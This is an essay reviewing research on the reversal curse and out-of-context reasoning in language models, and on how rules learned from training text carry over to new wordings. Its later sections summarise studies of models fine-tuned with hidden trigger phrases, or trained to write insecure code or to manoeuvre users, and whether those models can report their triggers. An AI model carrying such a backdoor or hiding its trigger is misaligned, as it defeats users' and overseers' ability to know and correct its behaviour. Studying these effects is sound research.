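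Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with Bao and colleagues' elaborate rules, but it repeated its original answer to 40 percent of Yoon and colleagues' much simpler negated questions. The most likely reason is that Bao and colleagues' prompts spelled out every rule and what "not" meant, and didn't require the model to override a familiar answer, as "What is not the capital of Spain?" does. Safety rules often create the same difficulty, because they forbid the model's most natural response, which is to answer the user's question.

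None of these tests involved a model acting on a safety rule, and most of the scores for small models are well below perfect. If a small model fine-tuned on a rule fails on a held-out wording, researchers should therefore test the original model with the reworded rule in its prompt. If the original model also fails, the wording was too hard for it before training.

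## Does training on a statement in one order teach it in the other?

When a statement is in a model's prompt, the model can nearly always use it in either order. If the prompt says that the customer at 12 Mill Lane is Ada Rossi, the model can say where Ada Rossi lives. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models often can't do this with statements that appeared only in their training data.

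Nearly all the research on this failure concerns names and facts rather than rules. Still, it is the most closely studied case of a model learning a statement and failing on an equivalent one, and researchers have a fairly detailed account of its cause.

### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a description that fits one person, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". These people don't exist, so a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on three groups of 30 facts. The name always came first in one group, and the description did in another. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Every fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

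The researchers then asked about the facts in wordings the model had not seen. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent is partly an effect of the scoring, since a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name.

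A model might learn a weak association in the reverse direction without producing the right name. To check this, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and found no detectable difference in any of the twelve runs. Other training settings, a different model (Llama-7b) and a training set more than ten times as large did not help either. But when the statement was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed it at least 97 percent of the time. So the models were able to answer the reversed question, but training on the statement had not taught them the association in that direction.

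A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When asked to name a child of those same parents, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for instance, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. The full gap is wider than these figures show, because the second question covered only the pairs GPT-4 had already got right. The evidence is weakened because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

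The third experiment comes closest to testing a rule. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 arbitrary question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". They turned each pair into an instruction in one of two forms, "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both forms require the same behaviour. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer, to show the model that it should act on the instructions. They tested the model on the other 100 pairs.

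Llama-1 models of three sizes answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when the instruction put the question before the answer. When the answer came first, they were right less than 7 percent of the time, which the researchers attributed to chance. The models did this poorly even though they had a thousand demonstrations of how to follow such instructions.

People also find it harder to recall things like the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as this one.

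### Why the reverse direction goes untrained

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn by predicting each piece of text from the pieces before it. When such a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it has to predict the description from the name. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that description more probable after that name. The model never has to predict the name from the description during this training.

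Training on "A is B" raises P(B | A), the probability of B given A, while the reversed question depends on P(A | B). Bayes' theorem links the two, so a coherent reasoner who raised one would usually raise the other. But a neural network can compute them from different weights, and next-word training does nothing to keep them consistent.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show this in a one-layer model small enough to work through by hand. The model stores its knowledge in a table of weights, with a column for each word it can read and a row for each name it can answer with. To answer "Who is Alice's husband?", it adds the "Alice" column to the "husband" column and picks the name with the highest total. The researchers define "wife" as "husband" with every sign flipped, because pretrained models tend to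 represent opposite relations this way.

Suppose the model trains on two facts, that Alice's husband is Bob and that Carol's husband is Dan. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the smallest weights that score each right answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin. For two couples, Ma and colleagues' proof gives the following weights, scaled up to whole numbers.

| Possible answer | "Alice" | "Carol" | "Bob" | "Dan" | "husband" |
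|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When asked for Alice's husband, the model gives Bob a score of 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else −3. When asked for Bob's wife, it takes Bob's column, which is all zeros, and subtracts the "husband" column. Alice and Carol both score 2, and Bob and Dan both score −2, so the model has learned that the answer is one of the women, but not which one.

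The zeros arise because "smallest" is measured by the nuclear norm, which is low when the rows of a table resemble one another. If the weight from Alice to Bob is 1 and the weight from Bob to Alice is g, the nuclear norm of the table containing only these weights is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is zero. No training sentence requires a weight from Bob to Alice, so training doesn't create one.

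Ma and colleagues propose adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force the model to have a weight from Alice to Alice and another from Bob to Bob. If those two weights and the weight from Alice to Bob are all 1, and g is the weight from Bob to Alice, the nuclear norm is √(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|). This is about 2.24 when g is 0 but only 2 when g is 1, because the two rows of the weight matrix are then identical. The solution with the smallest norm therefore includes a link from Bob to Alice, even though the training sentences don't include it. The researchers prove that the one-layer model then answers every reversed question correctly.

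The remedy worked less well in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 100 invented couples. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. When asked for Bob's wife, the model answered "Bob" about 60 percent of the time because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Adding the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" along with six repetitions of "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to about 50 percent, both for couples and for parents and children.

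That version is much closer to the reversed fact. It never calls Alice the wife of Bob by name, but it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice". The result is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were numbers that the model processes as one unit each, and 10 percent when they were names that it processes as three units each. Accuracy also ranged from 12 to 55 percent depending on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

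### The same material in the prompt and in training

Berglund and colleagues tested prompting only briefly, with one fact at a time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fuller comparison. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, where they put the whole training set or, for the largest sets, a random eighth of it. They then scored the model by which of several possible answers it considered most probable. There were four main sets of material:

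- The invented celebrities from the original study, with the right name competing against three wrong ones.
- A hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- Sixty-nine pairs of statements that together imply a third, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which imply that all troff are yomp.
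- About 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles on 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts mirrored the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammals".

On the reversed celebrity questions, the model was right almost every time when the material was in its prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would score 25 percent, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias toward those names as well as a failure to link the description to the right name. A low score on a multiple-choice test can thus make a model seem to have learned less than it has.

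Prompting had a smaller advantage on the made-up comparisons. The nonsense words may have been part of the reason, because the model also did much worse on the celebrity questions when nonsense replaced the names in the prompt. On the paired statements, fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than prompting. Some of these inferences need no logic, since a model that has read "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may produce "All X include Z" because it has learned to associate the words.

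Ordinary fine-tuning had its most encouraging result on the encyclopedia articles, where it did better than chance on reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model can also reach the answer through surrounding facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may accept "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings. This partial exception to the reversal curse is relevant to values because a developer's model spec usually surrounds a rule with reasons, examples and related rules. But inferring the answer from associated facts is less reliable than inferring it from the statement itself. The model did poorly on categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, even with the material in its prompt.

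Since the model could draw these inferences from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and then fine-tuned it on the results. One prompt asked the model to rephrase a single sentence and list anything that followed from it, with examples that included reversals. Another gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from one document given the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions to near the maximum and often beat prompting on the other datasets. It also improved answers to rephrased questions that kept the original direction.

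The method doesn't remove the reversal curse. The model reasons while the facts are in its prompt, and fine-tuning then stores the conclusions, which it would not have produced by itself. Many of these conclusions are statements in the reverse order. Training on each sentence separately worked better than training on whole augmented documents, perhaps because the model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text has already made predictable.

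Preliminary tests gave similar results when the model had to learn a procedure, an invented operation on formulas loosely modelled on taking a derivative. With few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was trained on them.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only two sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the smaller one did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some sets. They did not test reasoning models.

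### Training a model to fill in blanks

If the problem is that next-word training works in one direction, changing the training should help. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. On one set of reversed questions about invented people, GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-word prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed except within chosen stretches such as names. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. They also point out that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a training set the size of the internet.

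*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what blank-filling teaches by comparing two methods. In masked training, a model predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The second method keeps an ordinary next-word model but puts a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence. The researchers used BERT for the first method and Google's Gemma 3 4B for the second, except on a set of abstract symbols, for which they trained small models from scratch. Many of the training facts appeared in both orders, and the test covered facts that had appeared in only one. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions answered correctly, on which ordinary next-word training scored close to zero.

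| Material | Masked training | Next-word training with a blanked copy | First-named item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Made-up comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column matters most. If the model never had to fill in the first-named item, A in "A is B", it could not produce A when asked about B. The model therefore has to be trained to predict A from B, and seeing text on both sides of a blank is not enough. Ma and colleagues' results fit this, since the sentences that worked made "Alice" the answer to a question about a wife. The sentences that didn't work also had "Alice" as an answer, but only to a question that already contained the name.

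Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether a model that succeeds stores one fact it can use in both directions or two separate facts. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it named the missing item, once for each direction of a fact. The two recordings were far apart, whereas a single stored fact should have made them more alike than recordings for unrelated facts.

The model could still connect the two directions by applying the same reversing operation to every fact. The researchers looked for such an operation by subtracting the recording for the reversed fact from the recording for the original. They then trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from differences between two separate facts. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the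 same item. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The comparison of distances used 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated reversing operation.

A mathematical analysis of masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order, supports the same conclusion. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer version in which one weight sets how strongly seeing A supports answering B, and another sets how strongly seeing B supports answering A. Next-word training on "A is B" changes only the first weight. Blank-filling training sometimes hides A and has the model predict it from B, which raises the second.

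The model practised with B after the blank, but the reversed question puts B before it. Jeon and colleagues explain that the model can still answer because, in most current designs, a word's position affects how much attention the model pays to it, but not what the word contributes as evidence. The weight from B to A therefore works wherever B stands, provided that B gets enough attention. They tested this by changing only how a one-layer model keeps track of position. On sequences of ten symbols, the model answered 11.5 percent of reversed questions correctly with a design that mixes position into the evidence, 43.1 percent with RoPE, the most common current design, and 99.8 percent with one that keeps attention even more similar in the two directions. In this account, too, each direction has its own weight, and blank-filling succeeds because a single sentence can train both.

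Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned full-sized models on facts in one direction and tested them in the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. T-REx is a collection of general facts.

| Model | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
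| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.5 4B, a newer next-word model built for reasoning, answered at least 99 percent of questions about the same facts correctly in the trained direction. Its failure in the reverse direction shows that the reversal curse persists beyond the models of 2023. The test leaves open whether reasoning could help, because the researchers limited answers to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. With more room, a model asked for Bob's wife might list the couples from its training until it reached Bob.

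### When rewording does as much damage as reversal

The most informative result about equivalent wordings in general comes from a test that kept the direction the same. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA 8B on about 1,500 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions of the form "A's parent is whom?". They removed every paraphrase from the training data.

| Question | What the model has to name | Correct (percent) |
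|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B, as in training | 92.0 |
| Whose child is A? | B, as in training | 24.5 |
| Whose parent is B? | A, the reverse | 24.9 |
| Who is B's child? | A, the reverse | 46.7 |

"Whose child is A?" starts from the same person as the trained question and asks for the same name, only replacing "parent" with "child". Yet the model did as badly on it as on one of the reversed questions and much worse than on the other. When the researchers trained on "A is whose child?" instead, the model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 6 percent of the time. Their remedy hides whole names at once and adds some reversed statements and some sentences linking "parent" to "child". In this comparison, it raised scores on the three untrained questions by only one to four percentage points.

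GPT-3 did far better with new wordings in the original study, scoring 96.7 percent when the description came first in both training and test. The models differ, and swapping "parent" for "child" is a bigger change than most of the rewordings in GPT-3's test. But the training data probably matters too, because Berglund and colleagues stated each fact in 30 paraphrases, while He and colleagues stated it in one. If so, training on varied wordings helps a model handle new wordings but not a new order, because all 30 paraphrases kept the order fixed.

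In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) offer an explanation for LLaDA's sensitivity to wording. In its first layer, the model mixes the words for the relation, such as "parent", into its representation of the person the question mentions. The next eight layers use that mixture to look up the answer. Different wordings therefore produce different lookup keys for the same fact, and the model may not find the fact if the key is unlike those in training.

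The researchers used this to improve knowledge editing, which directly alters a model's weights to change a fact it has stored. They fitted the change to many versions of a single sentence with parts hidden, in both directions. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in Dream. Here too, the improvement comes from storing the fact twice, because the method installs a separate value for each direction.

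### From facts to rules

The experiment on instructions is the only one here that tests something like a rule. "When a caller asks for a customer's address, decline" and "Decline when a caller asks for a customer's address" mean the same thing, but a model trained on the text of the second practices predicting the request from the response, while acting on the rule requires the reverse. The experiment suggests that developers can easily guard against this by putting the trigger first or including both orders. Fine-tuning on conversations avoids the problem because the request always comes before the reply.

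The effect may be weaker for safety rules than it was in that experiment. Each of the 1,100 questions had its own arbitrary answer, and the model had to recall the right one. Under a safety rule, the model gives one familiar response, refusal, to many requests.

A model that has learned "If asked for a customer's address, refuse" may also fail to answer "What do you refuse to do?" The question gives the refusal and asks for the request, so this would be a failure to recall the rule in reverse, as when a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model might still refuse every caller who asked for an address. A model's poor answers about its own rules are therefore weak evidence that it lacks them, although some models can describe behaviour they have learned.

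These results do not show how models handle contrapositives, because the experiments did not test a negated conditional. Berglund and colleagues mention logical implications as a subject for future work, and their example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y". The second statement does not follow from the first, so a model would be right not to infer it.

Lampinen and colleagues' method is the easiest of the remedies to apply to rules. A developer could put a rule in the prompt, have a capable model write out its contrapositive and a range of indirect cases, and train on those as well. Reversing text mechanically is riskier, because it turns a conditional into its converse. "If you may share the address, the customer has agreed" becomes "If the customer has agreed, you may share the address", which would permit a model trained on it to give the sixteen-year-old's address to the magazine.

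## Can a model act on a rule it has only read during training?

The shop's supplier could fine-tune a model on the sentence "The assistant never gives out a customer's address without the customer's agreement" and never show it a conversation in which an assistant declines. If a caller then asked for Ada Rossi's street, the model would have to not only recall the sentence but also recognize that it applied and follow it. This is a practical form of out-of-context reasoning.

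Experiments since 2023 show that models can act on a rule they have only read during training, though unreliably. They also show that success can depend on how many wordings of the rule a model has read.

### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration in *Taken out of context*, using models that are now several generations old. They invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and then gave it a question and a chatbot's name. To pass as Pangolin, GPT-3 had to answer an English question in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

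GPT-3 scored at most 6 percent across the seven tasks when it was trained on 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot. The untrained model scored 2 percent, and the researchers thought the difference was noise. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17 percent. In another set of runs, they also included worked examples from three further chatbots and varied the share of paraphrases while keeping the training set the same size. The score on the seven tested chatbots was about zero with no paraphrases, but well above the untrained model's when only a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases.

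Berglund and colleagues did not establish why paraphrases help. A likely reason is that a model can predict a repeated sentence by memorising its words, whereas 300 paraphrases share little except their meaning. If so, a rule that a model spec states once, in one wording, may barely affect what the model does. Even with the paraphrases, though, GPT-3 failed more than 80% of the time.

Models found it much easier to recall a description than to act on it. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's habit when a new prompt asked for it, but they improved less at behaving that way. Part of the difficulty was the tasks themselves, since small models also did worse than larger ones when the description was in the prompt.

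A further experiment added reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The researchers asked a small Llama model, under the name Pangolin, to review films. They gave a small reward for a positive review and a much larger one for a review in German. A model that had read the descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88 percent of the time after 500 training steps. A model that had read only about the other chatbots never learned to earn the larger reward. So a description with little visible effect of its own can still influence what a model learns in later training. But the reward did not keep the behaviour tied to the name Pangolin, and the first model then tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names too.

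### When the examples point the other way

Developers who train a model on written rules usually also train it on example conversations, which may conflict with the rules. Meinke and Evans (2023) set up such a conflict with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Tell, don't show*. In the example conversations, the assistant refused every question about an ailing body part, such as an infected ear, and answered every question about a broken object, such as a chair. They left some body parts out of the examples and added statements, in 200 phrasings, that the assistant does give advice about two of them. They also included statements that matched the pattern in the examples, and statements about objects, to rule out a general push towards helpfulness as the cause of any effect.

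The statements shifted the model's answers in the stated direction, but only slightly. The log-odds of answering over refusing shifted by an average of 0.58, with a margin of error of 0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1 to 3 percent in the chance of answering. That seems to overstate the effect, because a shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8, which raises a 1 percent chance only to about 1.8 percent. By either figure, the model nearly always followed the examples. A written exception to a habit of refusing is close to a real safety rule, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a sentence in a spec will outweigh a few hundred conversations.

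Their second task tested rewording more directly. Models wrote short profiles of teachers from various countries. In the training examples, most teachers from Europe were of one sex and most from Africa were of the other. Added statements described the teachers of six countries missing from the examples, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. The statements about one European and one African country went against the pattern in the examples. The table shows the factor by which the statements multiplied the odds in the stated direction, converted from the reported averages. A value of 1 means no effect.

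| Test | GPT-3 175B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements use words such as "male" and "female", as the profiles do | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Statements use "men" and "women" instead | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Statements name only the country's largest cities | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Replacing "female" with "women" weakened the effect but did not remove it, so the models were not only matching words. The effect shrank further when the model had to connect a country with its cities. The tests involving countries and cities go beyond equivalent wording, since teachers in Rome need not resemble teachers in Italy as a whole.

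The two 2023 studies found different effects of model size. In one, larger models were better at imitating the chatbots, but in the other, Meinke and Evans found that statements had little more influence on a model with 175 billion parameters than on models with a few hundred million. This may be partly because imitating a chatbot requires skills that larger models are better at, such as writing German, while choosing between "male" and "female" does not.

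### Rules that take two steps

A rule can depend on a definition in another document. One page of a shop's handbook might say that everyone under eighteen is a "protected customer", and another page might say that clerks never share a protected customer's address. A model that has read the pages separately has to combine them before it can refuse to give out a sixteen-year-old's address.

In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues referred to Pangolin only as the assistant of an invented company, Latent AI. One set of training documents linked the company to Pangolin, and another linked Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9 percent across the seven tasks.

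In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, later revised), Balesni, Korbak and Evans ran a cleaner test with invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of these pairs, the training data also showed how to answer the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on another 243 pairs. The models knew the separate facts and usually gave the right city when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

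Balesni and colleagues suspect the model fails because it represents "Hay" in one form when producing the name as an answer and needs another form to look up facts about Hay. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model can then read it as input. Where the facts are stored could explain some failures, but not a complete failure. A model processes text through its layers in order, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies the spouse too late to look up the city. But randomly placed facts would be in the right order about half the time. The researchers also forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on each, which didn't help.

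Immediate answers became better than chance when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, or when the model learned only one fact in fine-tuning and already knew the other from pretraining. For instance, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly, though it could answer about 65 percent of the separate questions about real things such as Scala. The researchers could not explain why one familiar fact made such a difference, and the suspected mismatch between the two forms of a name doesn't explain it either.

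Newer work suggests that models struggle to combine facts silently even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, followed by three statements that each said another person was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Models pretrained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text did not reliably beat the 33 percent expected from guessing. The largest reached about 50 percent, but lost most of its advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Commercial models train on much more text, and Balesni and colleagues' comparison of leading models suggests that the gap between silent and written reasoning may narrow with scale.

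For most refusals, the model has to recall only one rule, because the customer's situation is in the prompt. The two-step results matter when a rule uses terms defined elsewhere, because the model must then recall both the rule and the definition. A developer can reduce the risk of failure by repeating the definition next to the rule in training, or by letting the model reason in writing before it acts.

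### From behaviour to description

Researchers have also tested the reverse, training a model on examples and then asking it for the description. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", which was Paris. They did the same with four other hidden cities. No training document identified any of the hidden cities, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from them. When asked, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time.

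GPT-3.5 also learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. It could often write out the function's definition, and it could work back from an output to an input, although it was trained only to go from input to output. This is an exception to the reversal curse, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest it occurred because the model already knew how to invert simple functions. Knowing a general pattern can therefore help a model answer in a direction it wasn't trained on, but an arbitrary link between two names gives it no pattern to use. The model's performance was inconsistent, and it failed on some of the more complicated functions.

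Fine-tuning worked better here than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with reversed facts. The setup favoured fine-tuning, because the prompt could include at most 200 examples and GPT-3.5 could not reason about them in writing.

Models can describe behaviour they were trained to show. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), and Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in three of its settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). The second team trained one model to prefer gambles to sure payments, another to write insecure code, and a third to manoeuvre a user into saying a particular word. When asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the models described their behaviour correctly 100 percent of the time for gambles,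 85 percent for code, and 56 or 66 percent for the word game, depending on the word.

Unlike these general tendencies, most rules have a condition, and models have much more trouble reporting the condition. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, then asked them to name the phrase. The score measured the overlap between the phrase and the best of up to 200 guesses, with 1 being a perfect match. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0.

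Training had taught the models to go from the phrase to the behaviour, so naming the phrase required the reverse. Shen and colleagues added reversed examples, which gave the model a response and asked what prompt had led to it, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's group also found that models could not name their triggers after ordinary training, but that reversed examples worked for larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. The smaller models needed a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded guesses when they set off the behaviour. That reward gives the model information about which guesses are right, so its success may owe as much to a guided search as to knowledge of its own training.

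A model that follows a conditional rule may not even report that the condition exists. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than before training at saying whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. Similarly, a model trained on the shop's rule might truthfully report that it keeps addresses private but be unable to say when it would share one.

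Researchers have also trained models to report on their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) taught models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and their predictions changed when further training changed their behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single add-on across many fine-tuned models, each with a known behaviour, to make a model state what it has learned.

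A model can combine a description it read in training with behaviour it sees in a conversation. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin, which answers in German; one that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently answered in one of these styles, and asked for its name. This calls for abduction, reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. The model has to reason from "answers in German" to "is Pangolin", which is the converse of the description, so the conclusion is only probable.

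After seeing German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when it saw no answers. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. This is weak evidence of abduction, because GPT-4o succeeded with only one chatbot, whose name it already favoured. In a more useful second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had read about Axolotl reached 50 percent after four rounds, while a copy that had not read about it took seven. Having read a description made the behaviour easier to train, as it had with Pangolin's film reviews.

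### One vector for many answers

Two accounts from 2025 explain how a model can get so much right without anything like a chain of inference. The first concerns what fine-tuning changes. In many of these experiments, researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, without changing the original model's weights. At a given layer, the original model turns an input x, a list of numbers, into Wx. An adapter changes the output to Wx + BAx, leaving out a scaling factor, and training changes only B and A.

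In the smallest possible adapter, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The adapter adds b multiplied by the number a·x, so the added part always lies along b and the input x affects only its size and sign. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one adapter of this kind, at a single layer, was enough for their models to describe their own behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used larger adapters, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. For most tasks, the vectors the adapters added were nearly parallel, both on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then replaced the adapter with one fixed vector, which often reproduced the generalization. A fixed vector that they trained directly often did too. For the model trained to play safe, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

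On this account, training finds a vector for a concept the model already had, and pushing the model along that vector changes both its choices and its answers to questions about itself. The model would then say it prefers risk without having looked back over its choices. The effect is specific to its subject. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vector for risky choices to questions about insecure code, at most 22 percent of the answers described the trained behaviour.

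A fixed vector that pushed a model towards "privacy" would carry over well to new wordings, since it would make the model more guarded whether a caller asked it to "share" an address or "stop withholding" it. But it would also make the model more guarded with a courier whom the customer had told the shop to help. The effect of a fixed vector can depend on conditions, though. Wang and colleagues' model took risks only when the trigger was present, even when the researchers added the same vector to every prompt. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the model attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger when there is one.

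The evidence for the vector account comes from a few narrow tasks and from training with adapters. In the tasks with hidden cities and functions, the researchers had to add the vector at the code name rather than everywhere. Retraining from a different random start gave quite different vectors, so training does not produce a single "Paris direction".

### Associations that look like inferences

The second account concerns which conclusions a model draws. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data gave each person one of five home cities, and also gave a language for a fifth of the people. A model that read that people in Paris speak French, and that Raul lives in Paris, should conclude that Raul speaks French. Other versions used arbitrary links, pairing cities with the wrong languages,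 countries with programming languages, professions with colours, or sports with music.

A model's score was the position, counting from zero, of the answer that fitted the training pattern when ten possible answers were ranked from most to least probable according to the model. Random ordering would average 4.5. A model that knew only that the answer was, say, a colour would average 2.

| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
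|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

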